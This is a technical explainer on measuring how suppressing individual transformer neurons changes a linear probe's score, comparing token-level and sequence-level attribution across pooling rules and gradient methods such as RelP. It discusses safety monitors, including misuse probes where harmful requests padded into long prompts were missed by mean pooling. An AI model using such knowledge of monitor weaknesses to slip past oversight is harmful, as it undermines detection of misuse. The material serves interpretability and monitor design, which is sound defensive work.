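# Token-level and sequence-level attribution of neuron effects on a probe's output

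## What is measured when a neuron is suppressed and a probe is read

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. To study what these numbers do, interpretability researchers can combine a probe with suppression. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property of the text from the activations, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack or whether a statement is true. Suppression, which many papers call ablation, means replacing one neuron's activation with zero or another reference value while the model runs. If this changes the probe's score, the neuron had an effect on that score.

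Attribution means stating how large the effect was and where it arose. A researcher can give a single number for the whole text, the sequence-level effect, or divide it among the tokens into token-level effects. Dividing it among the tokens can mean several things, and the single number depends on factors that have little to do with the neuron, such as how the probe combines its scores and the probe's depth in the model.

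### What a neuron does at one token

The model starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then adds to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, and each token has its own. A layer holds several attention heads and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which all read from the stream and add their results to it.

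The neurons are in the hidden layer of the MLP block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the block's output at a token as a sum over neurons of each neuron's activation at that token times its output vector. The output vector is a row of weights that stays the same at every token of every text, so only the activation varies. The activation is the dot product of the residual stream with the neuron's input weights, passed through a nonlinear function. A neuron with activation 2 at one token and 1 at another therefore writes in the same direction at both tokens, but twice as strongly at the first.

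*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studies OPT models, in which an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero and adds nothing. Many newer models use smoother activation functions that seldom output exactly zero, so whether a neuron "fires" at a token is a matter of degree. Papers also use the word "neuron" differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the hidden activations just described. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including coordinates of the MLP block's output. Findings about the output coordinates may not hold for hidden activations.

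A neuron writes to the residual stream at one token, and its effect can reach another token only through an attention head in a later layer. At token i, a head takes a weighted average of the residual streams at tokens 1 to i, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at token i. The weights sum to one and depend on the text. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the matrix of attention weights as lower-triangular, meaning that the entries that would let a token draw on a later one are zero. MLP blocks process each token independently, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the same division of labour. Layer normalisation also acts on each token separately, rescaling its vector by that vector's own size.

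### Switching the neuron off

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) suppresses a neuron by setting its activation to zero at every token except the first, leaving the other neurons in the layer unchanged. In many models the first token acts as an attention sink, meaning that attention heads give it a large share of their weight whatever it contains. Later layers then recompute their outputs from a residual stream that lacks the suppressed neuron's output.

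Zero is only one possible reference value. Arora and Wu's group mainly set units to their mean activation over a dataset. They consider zero simpler but note that it may push the model into states outside its normal range.

For a single text, Marks and colleagues define a unit's effect as the metric with the unit set to zero minus the metric in the ordinary run. Below, a positive change therefore means that the metric rose when the neuron was suppressed, so the neuron had been lowering it. Their metric is usually the difference between the log-probabilities of two possible next words, but in one experiment they applied the method to a linear classifier they had trained on a small model's activations to tell professors from nurses. This is close to suppressing a neuron and reading a probe, although most of the units they suppressed in that experiment were learned features, which are directions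 that a separate network (a sparse autoencoder) extracts from the activations.

### From many scores to one

A linear probe consists of a direction w and a bias b. Its score at token j is

s(j) = w · x(j) + b

where x(j) is the residual stream at token j in the layer where the probe sits. Researchers fit w and b on labelled texts and leave the model frozen, as in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). Of all the numbers in x(j), only the component along w counts. A neuron whose output vector lies at right angles to w cannot move the score directly, though it may still do so by way of later components.

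A probe produces n scores for a text of n tokens, but users usually want one verdict. A pooling rule combines the scores into one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the mean-pooled linear probe as the average of w · x(j) over all tokens. Averaging the vectors and then scoring the average gives the same result, because the probe is linear. Scoring first has the advantage of leaving a score at every token, which makes heat maps possible, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

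A last-token probe reads only the final position. Under causal attention, that is the only position with access to the entire input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to explain why computations that need the full input end up there. Attention pooling replaces the equal weights of mean pooling with learned ones. A trained query vector sets a weight for each token, and the probe scores the weighted average.

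Below, "maximum pooling" means taking the highest token score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses the term for a different operation, which takes the largest value in each dimension of the activation vectors across tokens. Those values can come from different tokens, so the probe scores a composite vector instead of any one token's activations, and there are no token scores to compare.

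A probe can lose accuracy if the rule for computing a sequence's score changes after training. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token did worse in all six comparisons when scored by its maximum over all tokens. On truthfulness the loss reached 0.10 AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A linear probe returns a score at any token, but that score may not track the intended property at tokens the probe was not trained on, which limits what a map of token-level effects can show.

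### Three answers to "which tokens?"

Suppose that, in the text "Wall Street fell sharply", a neuron fires at "Street" if "Wall" comes just before it, and suppressing the neuron lowers a finance probe's score at "sharply". It is then unclear whether the effect should be attributed to "Wall", "Street" or "sharply".

"Wall" is an input token, meaning a token in the prompt that helped cause the neuron to fire. "Street" is the firing position, where the neuron is active and the researcher suppresses it. "Sharply" is the reading position, where the researcher reads the probe's score. A heat map that colours one of these words looks the same whichever role the colour represents, so the caption has to state the role.

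When a neuron is active at position k, Voita and colleagues say that the sequence of tokens ending at k "triggered" it, which covers both the input tokens and the firing position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate inputs from outputs in *ADAG*, a system for describing attribution graphs. For a neuron at a given firing position, they compute one list with the share of its activation that each prompt token accounts for, and another with its contribution to the score of each possible next word. They use the term "locality bias" for the assumption that the token a neuron fires on is enough to describe the neuron. For a probe, the second list would hold the neuron's contributions to the probe's score at each reading position.

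Suppression shows the effects of a neuron's activation but gives no information about which input tokens produced it. To learn that, a researcher must do something else, such as replace "Wall" with another word and measure the neuron's activation. The other two kinds of position vary independently, and a complete account of suppression must track both.

### The effect table

For one neuron and one text, let E(i, j) be the probe's score at token j when the neuron is off only at token i, minus the score at token j in the ordinary run. These numbers form the neuron's effect table, with firing positions as rows and reading positions as columns. Each row is well defined because suppression can target one token at a time. Arora and colleagues similarly treat the same unit at different token positions as distinct nodes in their graphs. Both runs must process the same fixed text. If the model generated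 its own continuation, suppression could change the words, and the columns of the two runs would no longer match.

Almost half of the table's entries are exactly zero whatever the model's weights, because E(i, j) = 0 whenever the reading position j comes before the firing position i. Suppressing the neuron at token i changes the residual stream at that token, and MLP blocks and normalisation keep the change there. Later attention layers can copy it to tokens after i, but not to tokens before i, which cannot attend to token i or anything after it. This would not hold in an encoder such as BERT, where attention runs in both directions.

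For a text of n tokens, n(n + 1)/2 of the n² cells can be nonzero, which is 10 of 16 for four tokens and 500,500 of a million for a thousand. If no attention layer lies between the neuron and the probe, the effect can't move between token positions, so only the cells on the diagonal, where the firing and reading positions are the same, can be nonzero.

### A four-token example

This example has four tokens, one neuron, one attention head after the neuron, and a probe after the head. We assume the head reads and writes only along the probe direction, so single numbers can stand in for vectors. Just before the head, the four tokens have components 0, 2.0, 3.2 and 1.0 along that direction. The neuron's activations are 0, 2, 0 and 1, and it writes 0.6 per unit of activation. It therefore supplies 1.2 of the 2.0 at token 2 and 0.6 of the 1.0 at token 4.

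The head adds minus 2 times a weighted average of the components. Its attention weights stay fixed, although in a real model suppression can change them as well. Token 1 attends only to itself, and token 2 attends only to token 1. Token 3 puts half its weight on token 1 and half on token 2. Token 4 puts a quarter on token 1, a quarter on token 2 and half on itself. The probe's bias is minus 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
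|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary run:** component before the head | 0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighted average at the head | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head adds | 0 | 0 | -2.0 | -2.0 |
| Probe score | -1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | -2.0 |
| **Neuron at zero:** component before the head | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Weighted average at the head | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Head adds | 0 | 0 | -0.8 | -0.8 |
| Probe score | -1.0 | -0.2 | 1.4 | -1.4 |
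| **Change in score** | 0 | -1.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 |

Suppressing the neuron raises the probe's score at token 3 by 1.2, even though the neuron is inactive there. Without suppression, an attention head reads the neuron's output at token 2 and subtracts it at token 3.

The effect table is built by suppressing the neuron at one firing position at a time. With the neuron off at token 2 only, the component at token 2 falls by 1.2. The head at token 2 attends to token 1, which is unchanged, so the score at token 2 also falls by 1.2. At token 3 the weighted average falls by half of 1.2, or 0.6, and the head subtracts 1.2 less, so the score rises by 1.2. At token 4 the average falls by a quarter of 1.2, or 0.3, and the score rises by 0.6.

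Turning the neuron off only at token 4 lowers the component there by 0.6. But the head gives token 4 half its weight, so the average falls by 0.3 and the head subtracts 0.6 less, which leaves the score unchanged.

| Neuron off at | Read at token 1 | Read at token 2 | Read at token 3 | Read at token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (silent) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | – | -1.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
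| Token 3 (silent) | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Token 4 | – | – | – | 0 |
| All four tokens | 0 | -1.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 |

The dashes mark cells that causal attention keeps empty. The cell for token 4 on token 4 is zero because two opposite effects of 0.6 cancel. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that all influence between different positions passes through attention, while within one position some of it is direct and some passes through attention from the token to itself. The paper discusses learned features, but the same holds for neurons because it follows from the wiring of the transformer. The part that bypasses other intermediate components is usually called the direct effect, and the sum over all paths is called the total effect. At token 4, the direct effect of suppression is -0.6 and the total effect is 0.

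A probe placed before the head would measure only the direct part of the neuron's effect. This comparison keeps the same probe direction and bias, although in practice researchers train a new probe at each layer. Setting the neuron to zero at every token changes the pooled scores as follows.

| Pooling rule | Probe before the head | Probe after the head |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | -0.45 | +0.15 |
| Maximum | 0 | +0.4 |
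| Last token | -0.6 | +0.6 |

Each entry in the table is a correct sequence-level effect of the same neuron on the same text. Judged by the mean, the neuron raised the score when the probe is read before the head and lowered it when the probe is read after. Suppressing the neuron directly changes the four scores by a total of -1.8, and the head's response adds +2.4. The total change is therefore +0.6, which averages to the +0.15 in the table.

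### Dividing the pooled change

Under mean pooling the division among reading positions is exact. Write s(j) for the score at token j in the ordinary run and s′(j) for the score under suppression. The change in the mean is

(1/n) Σ s′(j) - (1/n) Σ s(j) = (1/n) Σ [s′(j) - s(j)]

and, since the bias cancels, each bracket equals w · [x′(j) - x(j)]. In the example the shares are 0, -0.3, +0.3 and +0.15, which add up to +0.15. Nothing in the derivation assumes that the model is linear. Attention may shift and later neurons may switch on or off, and the shares will still add up, because averaging happens after all of that. The probe itself need not be linear either, provided it scores each token separately before averaging.

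The identity applies only to the raw score. Many probes pass the pooled score through a sigmoid, which turns it into a probability. Here the mean rises from -0.45 to -0.30 and the probability from about 0.39 to about 0.43, but the 0.04 rise in probability cannot be divided uniquely among the tokens in the same way.

A last-token probe is read at only one position, token 4, so the total change cannot be divided among reading positions. It can still be divided among firing positions. In the column for token 4, firing at token 2 contributes +0.6 and firing at token 4 contributes 0. Much of the published work on next-word predictions is similar, with one output to explain and many positions where a unit might have fired. When Marks and colleagues sum a unit's effects over token positions, they are summing over firing positions.

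With maximum pooling, the change in the probe's output cannot be divided among tokens so simply. The highest score was 1.0, at token 2, and becomes 1.4, at token 3. The difference of 0.4 matches no token's own change. One could attribute it to token 3, whose score rose by 1.2, with the first 0.8 only bringing it level with token 2's original score. One could also start with token 2's fall of 1.2 and add the 1.6 by which token 3's new score exceeds token 2's. Both calculations give 0.4, but they attribute the change to different tokens.

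The effect table also doesn't contain enough information to determine the size of the change in the maximum, or even its sign. If the component at token 3 before the head is lowered from 3.2 to 2.0 and nothing else is altered, every cell of the effect table stays the same and the mean still rises by 0.15. But the ordinary scores are now -1.0, 1.0, -1.0 and -2.0, the scores under suppression are -1.0, -0.2, 0.2 and -1.4, and the maximum falls by 0.8 instead of rising by 0.4. The neuron never fired at token 3, yet lowering the component there reversed the sign of the change. The pooled change equals a single entry of the bottom row only when the same token has the maximum score in both runs.

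Attention pooling falls between the mean and the maximum. Its weights depend on the activations and must sum to one, as the formula in Kramár and colleagues shows, so a token whose own score does not change can gain or lose influence when the weight on another token changes. If the weights were fixed, the change would divide among tokens as it does under the mean, but in unequal shares.

### Adding up firing positions

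In the example, the other rows of the effect table add up to the bottom row because the attention weights are fixed, which makes everything after the neuron linear. The effects need not add up in a real model, where a later neuron can have a threshold. Suppose a later neuron activates by the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and it receives 0.8 from each of two positions where the first neuron fires. Its input is 1.6, so its activation is 0.6. Suppressing the first neuron at either position alone lowers that input to 0.8, so the later neuron's activation drops to 0 and the effect is -0.6. Suppressing the first neuron at both positions also has an effect of -0.6, but adding the two separate effects would give -1.2, twice the real change.

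Under mean pooling, a sequence-level effect can be divided among reading positions by arithmetic alone. Dividing it among firing positions assumes that the effects of suppressing the neuron at each position separately add up to the effect of suppressing it at every position at once. A researcher can test this assumption by measuring both.

The reference value affects the result in this direction too. Suppose the researcher sets the neuron to its average activation over the four tokens, 0.75, instead of zero. Tokens 2 and 4 now lose less activation than before, while tokens 1 and 3, where the neuron had been silent, gain activation and now have nonzero rows in the effect table. Token 1 matters most because the head gives it some weight at all four tokens. The scores change by -0.45, -1.65, +0.75 and +0.15, so the mean falls by 0.30, whereas suppression to zero raised it by 0.15. The neuron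 therefore lowered the probe's mean score on this text relative to zero activation, but its pattern of firing raised the mean relative to a constant activation of 0.75.

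## The case for one score per neuron over the whole sequence

A neuron's output vector is the same at every token, so setting that vector to zero deletes the neuron at every token of every text. Editing the weights cannot delete it at only some tokens. An engineer who wants to know how a probe would behave without the neuron therefore needs the sequence-level effect.

A second reason is that a misuse monitor usually classifies a prompt as a whole. In the set-up Kramár and colleagues describe, the system can step in when the pooled score exceeds a threshold, so a neuron affects the decision only if suppressing it moves the pooled score across that threshold.

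The third reason is that scoring each neuron once produces fewer false positives and lets researchers check whether an effect recurs. The models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* have between about 12,000 and 524,000 neurons. If a researcher tests every neuron in the smallest model, with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false positive on each test, about 12 neurons will pass by chance. Testing each neuron separately at 100 token positions raises the number of tests to 1.2 million and the number of chance passes to about 1,200. A researcher can also measure a neuron on a thousand texts to see whether its effect recurs. In ordinary prose, this check doesn't work for a single position such as the seventh token, because that token may be a name in one text and a comma in another.

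Some neurons also respond to a property of the text as a whole. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes neurons that are active on nearly all tokens of French text, or of code in one programming language. Fixing one such neuron at zero on all tokens raised the smallest model's next-word loss on French by 8% per sequence and hardly changed its loss on other kinds of text. In the largest model the rise was only 0.2%. The experiment measured the effect on next-word loss, not on a probe's output, but it is a case where one score per neuron loses little information.

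### Three ways to get one number

Let P stand for the pooling rule, s for the list of token scores in the ordinary run, and s′ for the list with the neuron off at every token. The most direct method runs the model twice on a text t and takes the difference:

D(t) = P(s′) - P(s)

With M texts, the researcher averages the differences:

D̄ = (1/M) Σ D(t)

This average gives each text equal weight. Under mean pooling, a researcher could instead average over the tokens of all texts combined, which gives longer texts more weight. If suppression changes the mean score by 1.0 in a 10-token text and by 0 in a 990-token text, the average over texts is 0.5 and the average over tokens is 0.01. The two averages agree when all texts have the same length.

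The third method switches the neuron off at one firing position at a time and adds up the results:

T(t) = Σ [P(s⁽ⁱ⁾) - P(s)]

where s⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of scores with the neuron off at token i only. T equals D if everything between the neuron and the pooled score is linear, as it is under mean pooling in the four-token example.

This agreement can fail under maximum pooling, where T can be 0 even when the neuron affects the probe's output. Suppose two tokens both score 2, the neuron contributes 1 to each of those scores, and every other token scores 0. Switching the neuron off at either token alone leaves the maximum at 2, so T is 0. Switching it off at both, as whole-sequence suppression does, lowers the maximum to 1, so D is -1.

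To avoid a separate model run for each token, researchers often use an attribution score to estimate the effect of suppressing a neuron at that token. Let a(i) be the neuron's activation at token i, and g(i) the gradient of the pooled score with respect to that activation. The estimated effect of setting a(i) to zero is -a(i)g(i), and these estimates sum to -Σ a(i)g(i). Suppressing the neuron across the whole sequence is equivalent to multiplying all its activations by a single factor and lowering that factor from 1 to 0. The derivative of the pooled score with respect to this factor, evaluated at 1, is Σ a(i)g(i), so the linear estimate of the effect is also -Σ a(i)g(i). The token-level gradient estimates therefore sum exactly to the gradient estimate for the whole sequence.

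Summing the score changes over the n reading positions gives n times the change in the mean, so the sum grows with the length of the text even when the neuron has the same effect at every position. To compare a short text with a long one, a researcher needs the mean or another rule that does not scale with n.

### What the pooling rule does to a neuron's score

Mean pooling is common in safety probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) averaged activations over the tokens of the model's answer and trained probes on these averages to detect unsafe exchanges. On one of their two datasets, the ordinary linear probe reached 96.5% AUROC. The average leaves out the prompt, so a neuron that fires only on prompt tokens can affect such a probe only if attention carries its effect into the answer.

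*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also pools over selected tokens, which differ by behaviour. In its example of a deception prompt, 7 of the 56 tokens are pooled. If a neuron shifts the score by 0.8 at each of those seven and nowhere else, its effect is 0.8 averaged over the seven and 0.1 averaged over all 56. For a probe that detects high-stakes situations, the researchers left out the chat template's formatting tokens, which made up 53% of a training example's tokens and were diluting the pooled signal. A per-neuron score should therefore be reported with the tokens it was pooled over.

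Dilution becomes severe in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts padded with code. Their mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones. A version that takes the highest value of a moving average missed 1.73% of attacks in long prompts, but raised false alarms on 13.55% of long harmless prompts. They settled on a probe that computes an attention-weighted average in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3.03% of attacks in long prompts and raised false alarms on 1.23% of long harmless ones. The work informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind runs in Gemini.

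Other probes use a softer version of the maximum. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a softmax probe, which averages the token scores using weights that grow exponentially with the scores, and a variant that averages window scores in the same way.

A hypothetical prompt shows how these rules apply to a neuron. Ten adjacent tokens score 3, and all others, including the last token, score 0. Suppressing the neuron lowers those ten scores to 2, and attention does not carry the effect to other tokens.

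| Pooling rule | Effect in a 100-token prompt | Effect in a 100,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | -0.1 | -0.0001 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax-weighted | -1.17 | -0.0045 |
| Highest token | -1 | -1 |
| Highest ten-token window | -1 | -1 |

The neuron does the same thing in both prompts, but its score is comparable across lengths only under the rules that take a maximum (and, trivially, under the last-token rule, which misses the neuron's effect). A maximum, however, ignores whatever the neuron does outside the highest-scoring token or window. Under the mean, the small effect in the long prompt is real, because the neuron has very little influence on that probe's output. To compare neurons across lengths under the mean, a researcher can rank them within each text and compare the ranks.

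Softmax weighting can also reverse the sign of a neuron's effect, so that raising one token's score lowers the score of the whole text. If two tokens score 4 and 0, the pooled score is 3.93. If a neuron raises the second token's score to 1, the pooled score falls to 3.86, because that token gains weight while still scoring far below the first.

The pooling rule can change the layer at which a probe picks up a signal. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compared prompts that forbid a model to mention a concept with prompts that leave the concept out. Under last-token pooling, the probe's output differed most at layer 3, by 0.28, and the gap shrank in deeper layers. Under mean pooling, it differed most at layer 1, by 0.63, and the gap stayed large through nearly the whole model. These are differences between prompts, so they are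 only indirect evidence about neurons. But they suggest that a neuron ranking made under one pooling rule may not hold under another, so it is safest to rank neurons under the rule the monitor uses.

### Ranking neurons for a concept

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, take the whole-sequence view further and remove token positions before they touch any neuron. They ran 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments through GPT-2 large, a model with 774 million parameters, and averaged the last layer's vectors over the tokens of each comment and then over the comments. They fed this "concept vector" back into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token. Then they zeroed the output weights of one neuron at a time and measured the effect on a list of hate-related words w:

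E = Σ |log p′(w) - log p(w)|

Here p and p′ are the probabilities before and after suppression. The number of model runs now grows only with the number of neurons, not the number of examples. The calculation skips all later layers when it converts the neuron's layer into word probabilities, so E covers only the direct effect. The calculation also drops the effect's sign, so a neuron that promotes hateful words can rank beside one that inhibits them.

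Averaging over tokens before suppressing a neuron gives a different result from averaging afterwards, because neurons are not linear. For example, a neuron's activation might be the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. If its inputs on two tokens are 0 and 1.8, its mean activation is 0.4. But the mean input is 0.9, which gives an activation of zero, so a ranking based on the averaged vector would miss the neuron.

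Kavuri and colleagues then switched off the ten top-ranked neurons and had the model predict the last token of ten hateful sentences. In every sentence, the correct token fell to a rank between 10,600 and 19,000. Its mean probability was about 0.000005, compared with 0.1 when they switched off neurons chosen by the baseline they consider strongest. The effect is large, but it is weak evidence that the neurons represent hate. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give the correct token a probability of about 0.00002, four times as high. Because all ten sentences were hateful, the test can't rule out that switching off these neurons damages the model's predictions on any text.

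They also argue that neurons chosen from a single sentence fail to transfer to others. Their main example is a baseline that leaves the correct token in first place even on the sentence it was fitted to, so there was no effect to transfer. But the strongest baseline did transfer between the two sentences they give details for. Neurons chosen from one pushed the correct token of the other down to about rank 34,000.

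The gender experiment is more informative. Kavuri and colleagues scored each neuron by the difference between its effects on masculine and feminine words, then tested whether the model still favoured the right gender's words after reading a biography. Switching off the top "female" neuron cut accuracy on women's biographies from 95% to 14%, while accuracy on men's stayed at about 98%. This pattern doesn't look like general damage, but the test compares the total probability of masculine words with that of feminine words, so anything that lowers the feminine total helps accuracy on men's biographies. The result supports the claim that a ranking without token positions can find single neurons with a large effect on a model's output. The same ranking might not find the neurons that move a probe, because a neuron can change a probe's score without changing the next word, or change the next word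 without changing the score.

### The per-neuron graph

A per-neuron graph has one node for each neuron, whatever the length of the text. An arrow from a neuron to the probe shows the neuron's sequence-level effect, and an arrow between two neurons shows the part of the effect that passes from one to the other. Researchers drop nodes and arrows whose effects are below a chosen size. With 100 neurons in different layers, at most 4,950 arrows can connect them. If each neuron had a separate node at each of 100 tokens, the maximum would be about 25 million.

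Marks and colleagues build both kinds of graph and choose between them by the type of text. Their grammar examples follow templates such as "The athlete that the managers like", where each slot plays the same role in every sentence, so they treat a unit at different positions as different nodes and average each node's effect over the examples. Free text has no such slots, so they add up a unit's effects over all token positions in each text and then average the sums over texts, which leaves one node per unit. This is the third method above, with gradient-based estimates instead of separate suppressions. They treat arrows the same way. The sums keep their signs, so opposite effects at different tokens can cancel.

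The researchers applied the free-text rule to their classifier of professors and nurses, a linear probe on activations averaged over the tokens of a biography. In its training data all professors were men and all nurses were women, so the probe could succeed by detecting gender. The graph had 67 learned features, few enough to examine individually. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession and suppressed them. On a balanced set of biographies, this raised the probe's accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered its agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

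For comparison, the researchers suppressed the 55 neurons, in their broad sense of the term, that most influenced the gender signal in the balanced set. Accuracy on profession rose to 75.5% and agreement with gender fell to 73.2%. A researcher can therefore use a per-neuron list to decide what to remove, although in this experiment it worked less well than a list of features. It worked much less well as an explanation, since the researchers could interpret essentially none of the neurons.

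For the model as a whole, such a graph can show which neurons to remove first to reduce false alarms, whether the same neurons drive a probe on two datasets, or whether one neuron acts through another in a later layer. It is less reliable for predicting the effect of removing several neurons together, because single effects need not add up. In the gender experiment in *NEAT*, switching off one "male" neuron lowered accuracy on men's biographies by 29 percentage points, switching off two more lowered it by another 57, and the next eight lowered it by only 7.

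The graph doesn't include the information needed to name its nodes. To decide which of the 67 features related to gender, Marks and colleagues went back to individual tokens. They looked at the passages where each feature was most active and at the next words it made more or less likely.

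## The case for a separate score at each token

A list of neurons with one score each cannot explain how a model processes a particular text, because it leaves out where each step happens. To continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has", a model must carry information from "secretaries" to "cars", the last token before the verb. An explanation has to identify the neurons that register the plural at "secretaries", the attention heads that move this information, and the neurons that favour a plural verb at "cars".

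A neuron writes along the same output vector wherever it fires, but the effect depends on the token. Attention heads may read from one position and not from another, and later neurons also respond to whatever else is in the residual stream there. Arora and colleagues used sentences in which a preposition and another noun follow the subject, and scored each neuron at each token by how much it contributed to Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb form. A layer-19 neuron that responds to plural subjects in English scored 0.151 at the subject, 0.037 at the preposition and 0.091 at the last noun.

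The score at the last noun is informative because the comparison pairs each sentence with a counterpart in which only the subject's number differs. A neuron scores zero wherever its activation is the same in both. The last noun is the same word in both sentences, so the neuron's activation there can differ only because attention has already brought information about the subject to that token. The neuron therefore responds to the word itself at "secretaries" and to something about an earlier word at "cars". The three scores add up to 0.279, and that total doesn't distinguish the two roles.

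Merging a neuron's tokens into one node can also create false paths in the graph. Suppose neuron A affects neuron B only at token 2, and B affects neuron C only at token 5, where A has no influence on B. A graph with one node per neuron has arrows from A to B and from B to C, so A appears to affect C through B. If B has a separate node for each token, the arrows don't connect, because the first ends at B's node for token 2 and the second starts at its node for token 5.

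### Deriving the score

Let m be a next-word score at the last token n, such as the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". A logit is the model's raw score for a word before it converts the scores to probabilities. As before, a(i) is the neuron's activation at token i and g(i) is a gradient, here ∂m/∂a(i), the rate at which m changes as that activation changes. Extending this rate in a straight line down to zero activation gives

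m(neuron off at i) ≈ m - a(i)g(i)

The token-level attribution score, c(i) = a(i)g(i), estimates how much the neuron's activation at token i contributed to m. Suppressing the neuron at that token removes the contribution, so the predicted change in m is -c(i). For example, if a neuron scores +0.3 for "have" over "has", suppressing it should lower m by about 0.3. Activations in Llama can be negative, so a positive score can also come from a negative activation and a negative gradient.

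The gradient depends on the route from the neuron to the output. Let v be the neuron's output vector, u the difference between the model's output vectors for the two words, and r the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream. We hold r fixed. If the neuron fires at the last token and no later component responds to it, its score is

c(n) = a(n) u · v / r

A neuron that fires at an earlier token needs an attention head to reach the last one. If a single head gives token i a fixed attention weight A(n, i) and multiplies what it reads by a matrix W, the score is

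c(i) = a(i) A(n, i) u · Wv / r

A real model has many such routes through many layers. One backward pass, which computes gradients from the output towards the input, adds up the contributions of all these routes for every neuron at every token.

The same derivation works for a linear probe at token j, whose score is s(j) = w · x(j) + b. The probe direction w takes the place of u, and r drops out because the probe reads the residual stream directly. The bias b doesn't affect the gradient. For a neuron that fires at the reading position, and for one that reaches it from token i through a single head, the scores are

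c(j, j) = a(j) w · v

c(i, j) = a(i) A(j, i) w · Wv

Neurons in layers after the probe get a score of zero. In the earlier four-token example, the neuron's activation at token 2 is 2 and w · v is 0.6. The head gives token 2 a weight of 0.5 when it writes at token 3, and it multiplies by -2. So c(2, 3) = 2 × 0.5 × (-2) × 0.6 = -1.2, and suppressing the neuron raised the probe's output at token 3 by 1.2. The score matches the measured effect exactly because the example holds the attention weights fixed. In a real model, suppressing the neuron also changes attention and later neurons, so the score and the measured effect can differ.

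Like suppression, the score does not identify which input tokens made the neuron fire. Finding those tokens requires an attribution profile, which traces the activation back to the prompt.

### How RelP computes it in one backward pass

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas suppressing a neuron is a large change, and the difference matters wherever the model is nonlinear. Llama's MLP blocks use the SiLU function, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 1, the multiplier and the output are both 0.73. The slope there is 0.93, so input times gradient attributes 0.93 to the input, which is more than the whole output.

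Integrated gradients, an older remedy, moves the activation in steps from a reference value to its actual value and averages the gradients along the way. Each step requires a backward pass, and Arora and colleagues used ten steps. They got better results with relevance patching (RelP), which requires only one backward pass. *RelP* (2025) presents the method, which Arora's group also developed concurrently.

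RelP first runs the model normally on the text and stores the activations. It then computes gradients backwards from the chosen output, treating certain quantities as constants with the values they had in that run, and multiplies each neuron's activation at each token by the resulting gradient.

| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from several tokens | Holds the weights fixed |
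| Normalisation | A vector divided by a measure of its own size | Holds the divisor fixed |
| SiLU | An input times a multiplier that depends on it | Holds the multiplier fixed |
| Multiplication in the MLP block | The product of two numbers that both depend on the residual stream | Halves the gradient to each number |

These changes turn the model into a replacement model, which gives the same output on this text but follows simpler rules in the backward pass. In the SiLU example, RelP uses the multiplier 0.73 as the slope, so it credits the input with 0.73, which is exactly the output.

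The last row of the table is the half rule. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate that passes through SiLU and a second value. Suppose the gate is 2 and the second value is 3. The SiLU multiplier for an input of 2 is 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. The gradient for the gate is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, and multiplying it by the gate gives an attribution of 5.28. The gradient for the second value is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, and multiplying it by 3 also gives 5.28. The two attributions would total 10.56, twice the activation. Halving both gradients reduces each attribution to 2.64, so they add up to 5.28.

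Under these rules, the scores of all coordinates of the residual stream, summed over all tokens, have the same total at every depth. When an output is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, with no added constant, the products of each input and its gradient add up to the output. The products also add up to the output for attention, normalisation and SiLU once RelP holds the quantities in the table fixed, and for the multiplication once the half rule is applied. The total is m for a next-word score and s(j) - b for a probe, because the bias b is a constant that does not depend on any activation.

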